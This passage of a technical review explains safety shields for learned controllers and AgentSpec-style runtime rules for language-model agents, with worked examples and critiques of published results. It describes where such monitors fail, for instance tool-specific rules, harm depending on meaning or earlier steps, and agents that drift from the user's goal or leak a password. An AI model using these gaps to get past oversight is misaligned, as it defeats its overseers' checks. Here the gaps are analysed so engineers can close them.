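Whoever writes the rules still has to decide which one to relax. They could add an exception to the second rule for inputs that meet the first rule's condition, but then the system would output y₂ for as long as such inputs arrive, which the second engineer wanted to prevent. Katz suggests running the check after adding each rule and again after each repair.

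Katz does not report trying this on a real set of rules, and it could take too much computation because each added rule multiplies the number of combinations. Twenty rules with four states each have about a trillion combinations, though a system may reach only a small fraction of them. Katz expects scenarios to be easier to check than ordinary code because they interact only by requesting, waiting for and blocking events.

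The checker tries every output that the rules allow, without using the network's weights. These outputs include every choice the real network could make. If the checker finds no deadlock, none can occur with any network, including one that developers retrain later.

This caution can produce false alarms. For example, the network could receive the input (1, 2) three times, which does not meet the first rule's condition, and choose y₂ each time. A single input of (2, 1) would then lead to the same deadlock, with both outputs blocked. The checker would report this deadlock even if the real network always answers (1, 2) with y₁, so that it can't happen. The original sequence is a fault for every network, because the first rule leaves only y₂ in the first three rounds.

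### Allowed actions that are unsafe

Engineers can prevent deadlocks without a checker by reserving one action that no rule may block, as the DeepRM rule does with "pass". Doing nothing is harmless for a job scheduler, but Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a default safe action is not always feasible in complex, changing environments.

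Suppose a warehouse cart can drive forward, reverse or stop. One rule blocks "forward" when someone stands ahead, and another blocks "stop" in front of a fire exit. When both rules apply, the cart reverses, and it may hit someone behind it if no rule prevents that. A deadlock check misses this problem because the rules still allow an action. If an engineer adds the missing rule, the rules block all three actions in that situation, and the check can find the deadlock.

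A system can also follow its rules at every step and still reach a point where it can't avoid an accident. Suppose the cart must not cross a line on the floor. Once a second, its controller raises the cart's speed by 1 metre per second, lowers it by the same amount or leaves it unchanged. The cart then moves at the new speed until the next decision. A rule blocks every action that would take the cart over the line within the next second. The cart is 9 metres from the line and moving at 3 metres per second when the network chooses to speed up.

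| Decision | Distance to the line | Speed | Action | Distance afterwards | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 m | 3 m/s | speed up | 5 m | 4 m/s |
| 2 | 5 m | 4 m/s | brake | 2 m | 3 m/s |
| 3 | 2 m | 3 m/s | brake | 0 m | 2 m/s |
| 4 | 0 m | 2 m/s | none allowed | – | – |

At the fourth decision, even braking leaves a speed of 1 metre per second, which takes the cart over the line. The rule blocks all three actions, but by then it is too late. The mistake was the first decision, which the rule allowed. A cart that brakes at every decision from speed s still travels

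(s − 1) + (s − 2) + … + 1 = s(s − 1)/2 metres.

At 4 metres per second the cart needs 6 metres to stop, and it had only 5. The rule should have blocked any action that leaves the cart without enough room to stop. An engineer can work out the formula for this by hand for a cart, but this is much harder when several requirements interact.

### How a shield plans ahead

A shield is an override component that engineers either compute from a formal specification and a model of the environment or check against them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) explain the computation with a water tank whose controller opens and closes an inlet valve. The water level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds.

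They write these requirements in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. The operator G means "at every moment", and X means "at the next moment", here one second later. The requirement for the level is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100),

and the one for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. A matching formula applies the same rule to opening. In the environment model, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres per second.

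Alshiekh and colleagues combine the specification and the model into a game. In each turn, the environment picks an observation and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if the system never enters an unsafe state. The winning region, W, is the set of states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does.

To find W, a program starts with all the safe states. It removes every state in which the environment can leave the controller without an action that leads to a remaining state. Each removal can leave other states without such an action, so the program repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. For the cart, it would first remove the state with 0 metres left and a speed of 2, then the one with 2 metres and a speed of 3, and then the one with 5 metres and a speed of 4. The shield would therefore block "speed up" at the first decision.

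In game state g, after observation l, the shield permits the actions

{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W },

where δ gives the next state. The tank's game has 602 states, and its shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres while nothing flows out. From 94 litres, the level could reach 100. At the other end, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, since closing it means three seconds without inflow and a possible loss of 3 litres.

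This shield can't deadlock while the environment behaves as modelled, because for every state in W and every possible observation, at least one action leads back into W. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation that the controller cannot prevent.

If the starting state is outside W, no shield can enforce the specification. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) defines a specification as realizable if the controller has a winning strategy. Katz's two rules are unrealizable together, because four inputs of (2, 1) cause a deadlock that the controller cannot avoid. The cart's requirement is realizable from its starting position, since the controller can avoid the line by not speeding up.

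An unrealizable specification can be hard to repair because a single sequence of events may not explain the problem. The explanation has to show how the environment can lead to a violation whatever actions the controller tries. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to explain why no shield exists.

### Shields in the 2017 experiments

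Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the video game Seaquest and a water tank. Computing the shields took at most 2 seconds for the grid worlds, the car and the tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In every domain, the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and they usually learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield enforced its rules about surfacing without changing the agent's performance.

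A shield may need very little information. In the driving example, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moves 3 pixels and can turn by up to 7.5 degrees per step, so it needs roughly 23 pixels to turn parallel to a wall straight ahead, well within the 60-pixel warning distance.

These results are good evidence that a shield doesn't have to harm learning. They are weaker evidence for real machines, because the researchers ran the experiments in simulations whose behaviour they could describe in advance. For the grid-world shields, they used exact models.

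### Shields for continuous movement

A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so a program can't go through its states one by one. Kim and colleagues instead use an extension of temporal logic whose formulas can contain real numbers. They call a shield "proper" if it can always return a permitted action. Let a be an action, o an observation, h the part of the past that the shield remembers, and φ the specification. Before deployment, a solver checks that

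for every o and h, there is an a for which φ(a, o, h) is true.

This is stricter than satisfiability, which requires only one combination of o, h and a that satisfies the rules. A satisfiable specification can still leave the robot without a permitted action in other situations.

Rules that depend on the past are more likely to leave no allowed action. To stop a robot from moving in loops, Kim and colleagues forbid it to re-enter a region for a set number of steps. Suppose an agent moves along a row of regions, at most one region per step, and may not occupy any region it occupied in the previous two steps. When it reaches the end of the row, it may neither stay nor go back. A realizability check finds this problem before deployment, even if the agent never reaches the end of the row in testing.

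The check is not guaranteed to finish if formulas can refer freely to earlier values. Kim and colleagues prove that it can always finish for a more limited class of formulas, in which the current state and action must fully determine the next values that matter for safety. A formula can then use a predicted position instead of an earlier one. Wheels that slip unpredictably would violate this requirement.

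Continuous actions also allow smaller corrections. When an agent proposes an unsafe speed, the shield can return the closest safe speed. This gives a way to choose a replacement, which Katz's blocking rules lack for continuous outputs.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that has to reach a target in an unfamiliar rectangular room. The start, the target and the obstacles change in each trial. The robot receives 23 lidar readings from all directions, its own position and heading, and the target's coordinates. It then chooses a forward speed and a turning speed. After 500 training episodes, the robot without a shield reached the target in 98.1 percent of trials and collided in 1.2 percent.

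They report that the shield did not reduce the success rate. They credit this to the rule against loops and to corrections that stay close to the agent's own choice.

In a related study, *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured how much a shield slows an agent down. They trained more than 250 agents for Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task, and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found that each could hit a wall on some inputs. The table gives the five agents' results with and without a shield.

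| Agent | Collisions without shield | Collisions with shield | Actions overridden | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.33% | 0% | 9.6% | 40.0 times |
| 66 | 0.21% | 0% | 5.6% | 32.5 times |
| 239 | 0.27% | 0% | 5.3% | 36.3 times |
| 251 | 0.41% | 0% | 11.0% | 31.1 times |
| 258 | 0.62% | 0% | 10.9% | 35.5 times |

The shield prevented every collision, but it overrode far more actions than there would have been collisions without it, and many of those actions would probably have turned out well. The overhead is large because the shield checks every decision, including the roughly nine in ten that it does not change.

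Whether this is too slow depends on the original running time. If an agent needs a tenth of a millisecond per decision, 40 times as long is 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot that decides ten times a second. Corsi and colleagues propose using a verifier before deployment to find regions of the input space where the agent is provably safe, then running the shield only outside those regions. They report that this reduces the overhead significantly.

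### If the specification, the model or the sensors are wrong

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes shielding as a method that ensures provable safety. The main objection is that the proof depends on the specification, the environment model and the sensor readings, and an error in any of them can make the guarantee worthless.

A small example from Kim and colleagues shows how easily a specification can go wrong. An agent has a position x between 0 and 1 and must never move below 0. An action a moves it to x + a, and the rule, which they call highly simplified, is

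at every moment, if 0 < x ≤ 1, then a must not be less than −x.

If an agent at 0.3 selects a move of −0.5, it gets the closest permitted action, −0.3, and lands on 0. The condition 0 < x is then false, so the rule permits every action, including a move below 0. The example excludes 0 from the possible positions, but the rule does not stop the agent from reaching it. Replacing 0 < x with 0 ≤ x fixes the problem.

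A realizability check can't reveal this mistake, because the faulty rule always leaves an action. Katz responds to the general problem by noting that engineers can verify other properties besides the absence of deadlocks. A checker given the movement equation and the property "x is never negative" would find the mistake, but somebody has to think of that property first.

The need for an environment model is a similar difficulty, and Alshiekh and colleagues call it the main downside of their approach. They argue that some model is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, because without one nobody could know which actions to allow. The model can be coarse, as long as it covers everything the real environment might do. For the tank, it is enough to know that the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second.

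Kim and colleagues also reply that a partial model of the safety-relevant movement is often enough. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) add that, with this small model, building a shield usually takes less computation than verifying the entire system, because the shield treats the learned controller as a black box. These replies are convincing about how much detail the model needs, but that detail still has to be correct. For example, if a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 102.

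The tank's shield would also stop protecting it after some modelling errors. When the environment does something the model rules out, the game of Alshiekh and colleagues enters a "paradise state", in which the controller has won and the shield permits every action from then on. This is mathematically sound because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, but in a real plant it would remove the protection just when something unexpected has happened. An engineer could use entry into this state as an alarm and switch to a fallback.

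A more cautious model reduces this risk but restricts the controller. If a person might step out 2 metres in front of the warehouse cart at any time, the cart may not travel faster than 2 metres per second, because it needs 3 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. Allowing for increasingly dangerous surprises can leave the controller with no useful action, or make the specification unrealizable. Goodall (2024) argues in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* that the assumptions behind classical shields make them hard to use in complex environments. Goodall's method uses an approximate model instead and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

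Sensor errors are easiest to handle when engineers know how large they can be. If the cart's distance reading may be wrong by up to 1 metre, the shield can require a reading of at least 7 metres at a speed of 4, instead of the 6 metres that would be enough with an exact reading. A safety margin does not help when the sensor misses an obstacle because it lies between two lidar rays. Even with 23 evenly spaced rays, the gap between neighbouring rays is about 27 centimetres at a distance of 1 metre. The shield would permit the robot to drive into an obstacle in that gap, even though the proof that a permitted action always exists would still be correct.

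## Override rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a payment service or a program that runs code. The model reads the user's request, outputs a call to a tool, receives the result and decides on the next call. A warehouse cart has only a few possible actions, but the model can output any text, so engineers can't list every call it might make. An override rule therefore has to describe a whole class of calls. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) proposed a small language for writing such rules.

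### Trigger, check and enforcement

An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger event, conditions to test when that event occurs, and a response to carry out if all the conditions hold. The rule can be triggered when the agent is about to take a certain action, when its surroundings have changed, or when it is about to finish the task. Each condition is a small function that returns true or false and can use the user's request, the planned action and the record of earlier steps.

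The third part is the enforcement. AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user whether to proceed, carry out a predefined action, or tell the language model which rule it broke and have it plan something else. The last option gives the weakest guarantee because it relies on the same model that planned the wrong action.

The trigger and the conditions together correspond to P and Q in Katz's triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩, and the enforcement corresponds to α. In a rule about payments, "the agent is about to transfer money" and "the recipient is not a family member" both describe the output, so they belong to Q. A condition on the user's request or on earlier steps belongs to P.

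### Asking before files are deleted

This rule, in AgentSpec's notation, makes an agent ask before it deletes files:

```
rule @ask_before_deleting
trigger PythonREPL
check
    is_destructive_cmd
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

PythonREPL is the tool that runs the agent's programs. Suppose a user asks the agent to free some disk space.

1. The model writes a program that deletes old installers from the downloads folder, and calls the tool to run it.
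2. The call matches the trigger, so AgentSpec holds the program back and tests the condition.
3. The function finds a delete command in the program's text and returns true.
4. AgentSpec asks the user. If the user agrees, the program runs unchanged. If not, the agent ends the task.

A program that only lists the folder's contents also matches the trigger, but the condition is false, so it runs without a question.

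The rule works only as well as the function that checks its condition. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two kinds of error with a similar rule. That rule raises false alarms when an agent deletes temporary files, which an engineer can fix by adding an exception. It can also miss a program that deletes a folder through a different Python command, and catching this requires another condition.

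### When several rules apply at once

Combined scenarios block every output that any of them blocks, so their order doesn't matter. AgentSpec's definition instead applies each activated rule's enforcement in turn to the agent's planned actions, without setting an order or priority between rules.

Suppose a second rule replaces every deletion with a predefined action that moves the files to a recycling folder. When the agent plans a deletion, both rules apply. If the second rule acts first, the user can still refuse and end the task. If the first rule acts first and the user refuses, the second rule can still move the files under a literal reading of the definition. Katz found the same problem in ordinary patches. An engineer who uses several replacing rules would have to set their order by hand.

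After a block, Katz's central program takes the option with the network's next-highest score. A language-model agent usually proposes a single call, with no ranked alternatives, so either the model plans again or the agent stops. Because stopping is always possible, AgentSpec rules need not leave an agent without a permitted step, the condition that deadlock checks on rule sets are meant to detect. However, stopping can leave a job half done, for instance when an agent has cancelled a customer's old booking but not yet made the new one.

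### Trials with hand-written rules

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on an agent that writes and runs code, a simulated household robot, and the self-driving car software Apollo.

| System | Risky cases | Rules | Result with the rules | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent | 750 instructions | 25 | 333 of 422 attempted programs flagged | no figure |
| Household robot | 250 tasks | 12 | no hazardous task completed | 54.26%, down from 58.62% |
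| Apollo | 8 scenarios | 6 | no traffic law broken | no figure |

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in over 90 percent of the code cases, but the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, which is 79 percent. The higher figure fits if one leaves out the 58 programs in two categories where the rules flagged nothing. The researchers inspected those programs and found that the agent had not written the flaw it was asked for. The rules flagged 91 percent of the remaining 364 programs. Most of the misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged 3 of 25 programs.

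The researchers acted as the user, examined the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. A real user with less time or knowledge might approve a harmful program or refuse a harmless one. The agent ran no code for the other 328 instructions, including all 30 that asked it to delete sensitive files, so the trial did not test how well a rule against deletion works.

The household results are clearer. Without rules, the robot completed between 15 and 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in nine of the ten categories, and none in the tenth. With rules, it completed no hazardous tasks, but the rules also prevented about one in thirteen of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed. One rule, which covered 96 of the 250 risky cases, lets the robot pour only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, such as houseplants. A list of permitted objects also covers hazards that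 nobody thought of, but it blocks any safe object missing from the list.

The driving result is the weakest evidence of the three. Wang and colleagues took both the eight scenarios and the rules from an earlier project on repairing driving behaviour, so the trial mainly shows that AgentSpec can express those rules, not how they would perform on other roads.

The checks take very little time, unlike the repeated model runs that sampling needs. Reading in a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Testing the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, which ran for 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot agent, which ran for 9.82 seconds. The check times don't include waiting for a user's reply or for the language model to plan again.

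### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, so Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write them. They gave it three sample rules and a description of the agent and its tools. For the code agent and the robot, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.26 percent of the risky code. For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. o1 received no example cases for the driving scenarios, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight.

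The precision and recall labels on the robot's figures are probably swapped. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, and recall is the detection rate. Wang and colleagues label the 95.56 percent as precision but describe it as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall. They label the 70.96 percent as recall but use the safe tasks to calculate it, and only precision depends on safe tasks.

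The arithmetic supports the same conclusion. After 25 of the 250 risky cases were used as examples, 225 were left, and 215 of 225 is 95.56 percent. No whole number of cases out of 225 gives 70.96 percent, but 215 correct alarms and 88 false ones would give that precision. The abstract of the conference version by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2026) still uses the original labels.

The difference matters for automating rule-writing. If the figures are labeled correctly, the rules seldom raise a false alarm but miss three in ten hazards. If the labels are swapped, the rules catch nearly every hazard, but three in ten of their alarms are false. One of o1's rules fits the second description well. O1 was given a guideline against pouring liquids with unsafe results and wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

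Other rules were too narrow. Some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples, and one did not block putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. In the driving scenarios, o1's rules applied the speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. They also made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following and overtaking. A language model can evidently produce a useful first draft, but somebody has to test it on ordinary tasks as well as risky ones.

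### Tests by other researchers

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that each system for enforcing rules on agents comes with its own benchmark, which makes independent tests valuable. Ma and colleagues labelled recorded runs of code agents and household robots as safe or unsafe by hand, then tested expert-written AgentSpec rules on them.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Unsafe runs missed |
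|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.4% | 97.4% | 31 | 1 of 38 |
| Household robot | 100% | 32.7% | 0 | 35 of 52 |

The code rules caught almost all the unsafe runs, but nearly half of their alarms were false. If the test set had the same mix of safe and unsafe runs as the full collection, it contained about 42 safe runs, and the rules flagged roughly three quarters of them. The false-alarm rate is probably lower in everyday use, because Ma and colleagues generated the safe programs to resemble the unsafe ones.

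The household rules missed two thirds of the unsafe runs, although Wang and colleagues had reported no hazardous tasks completed on the same benchmark. The results probably differ because Ma and colleagues also labelled a run unsafe if the robot went near a danger zone without precautions or carried liquid close to electronics, even if no accident followed. A rule that checks only the final act of pouring cannot catch these cases.

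Ma and colleagues wanted to show that their method, which revises expert rules using labelled runs, improves on the original rules. Its recall on the household runs was 94.2 percent. However, the counts add up to all 52 unsafe runs in the collection, so they apparently tested the revised rules on runs they had used to revise them.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentSpec on ordinary office work. Its 207 tasks included changing airline bookings, handling retail orders and completing long jobs with files and documents. It ran each task with four language models and counted how often an agent broke a policy, such as the airline's conditions for cancelling. The table gives simple averages over the four models.

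| Tasks | No policy broken, without rules | No policy broken, with AgentSpec | Completed with no policy broken, without rules | Completed with no policy broken, with AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 65.5% | 77.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% |
| Retail (114) | 88.2% | 88.8% | 33.1% | 29.8% |
| Long jobs (43) | 51.2% | 64.0% | 5.2% | 2.9% |

AgentSpec helped on the airline tasks but made almost no difference to policy violations on the retail tasks. The small drops in completed retail tasks and long jobs could be due to chance. An agent can also avoid violations by getting nothing done. With AgentSpec, the smallest OpenAI model in the test broke no policy in 93 percent of the long jobs, but it completed none of them without a violation.

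The system that He and colleagues built had no violations and completed 70 percent of the airline tasks on average. It makes the agent write a plan, verifies the plan before the first tool call, and uses it to suggest another route when a monitor blocks a call. Zero violations were nearly guaranteed by design, because the monitor enforces the same specifications that the researchers used to count violations. The gain in completed tasks is more informative, and it suggests that agents need both the block and help afterward. On the airline tasks, this system cost roughly two to seven times as much per task as AgentSpec.

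### Named actions, meanings and sequences

A rule works best if the harm is visible in the name of the action, such as "pour" or "transfer", or in a value that a few lines of code can test, such as the amount of a payment. Relying on these names and values also ties the rule to one set of tools. For example, a rule about sending a channel message in a chat program does not apply to sending an email, even if the text is the same. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec rules written for one set of tools caught almost nothing on another.

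Harm that depends on meaning is harder to express as a rule's condition. Wang and colleagues use the request "transfer $100 to Bob", where Bob is usually the user's son but could also be a new colleague. A rule can compare the recipient with a list of relatives, but it can't determine which Bob the user meant, so it has to prompt the user. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes a wider mismatch between rules and failures. Its three AgentSpec rules cover file deletion, data uploads and access to system files, but the failures it studies include an agent gradually replacing the user's goal with another, which can happen without any deletion or upload.

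Whether an agent's action is acceptable can depend on its earlier steps. Ma and colleagues note that reading a password file and contacting an outside service can each be routine, but contacting the service after reading the file may leak the password. In He and colleagues' airline tasks, an agent may cancel a booking only after checking that the customer has not already flown part of it. An AgentSpec rule could look for that check in the record of earlier steps, which its conditions can use. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), rules in existing systems mostly test single calls, though they can check a limited history with enough custom code.

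Blocking an action does not enforce a rule that requires the agent to do something later. For example, one policy for the long jobs requires an agent that has written a file to read it back afterwards. The write is allowed, and the agent breaks the policy only by never reading the file. AgentSpec's third kind of trigger, which fires when the agent is about to finish, partly solves this problem. A rule can then check whether the agent has read the file back and, if not, read it as a predefined action. The rule does nothing if the agent crashes or runs out of time before it tries to finish.
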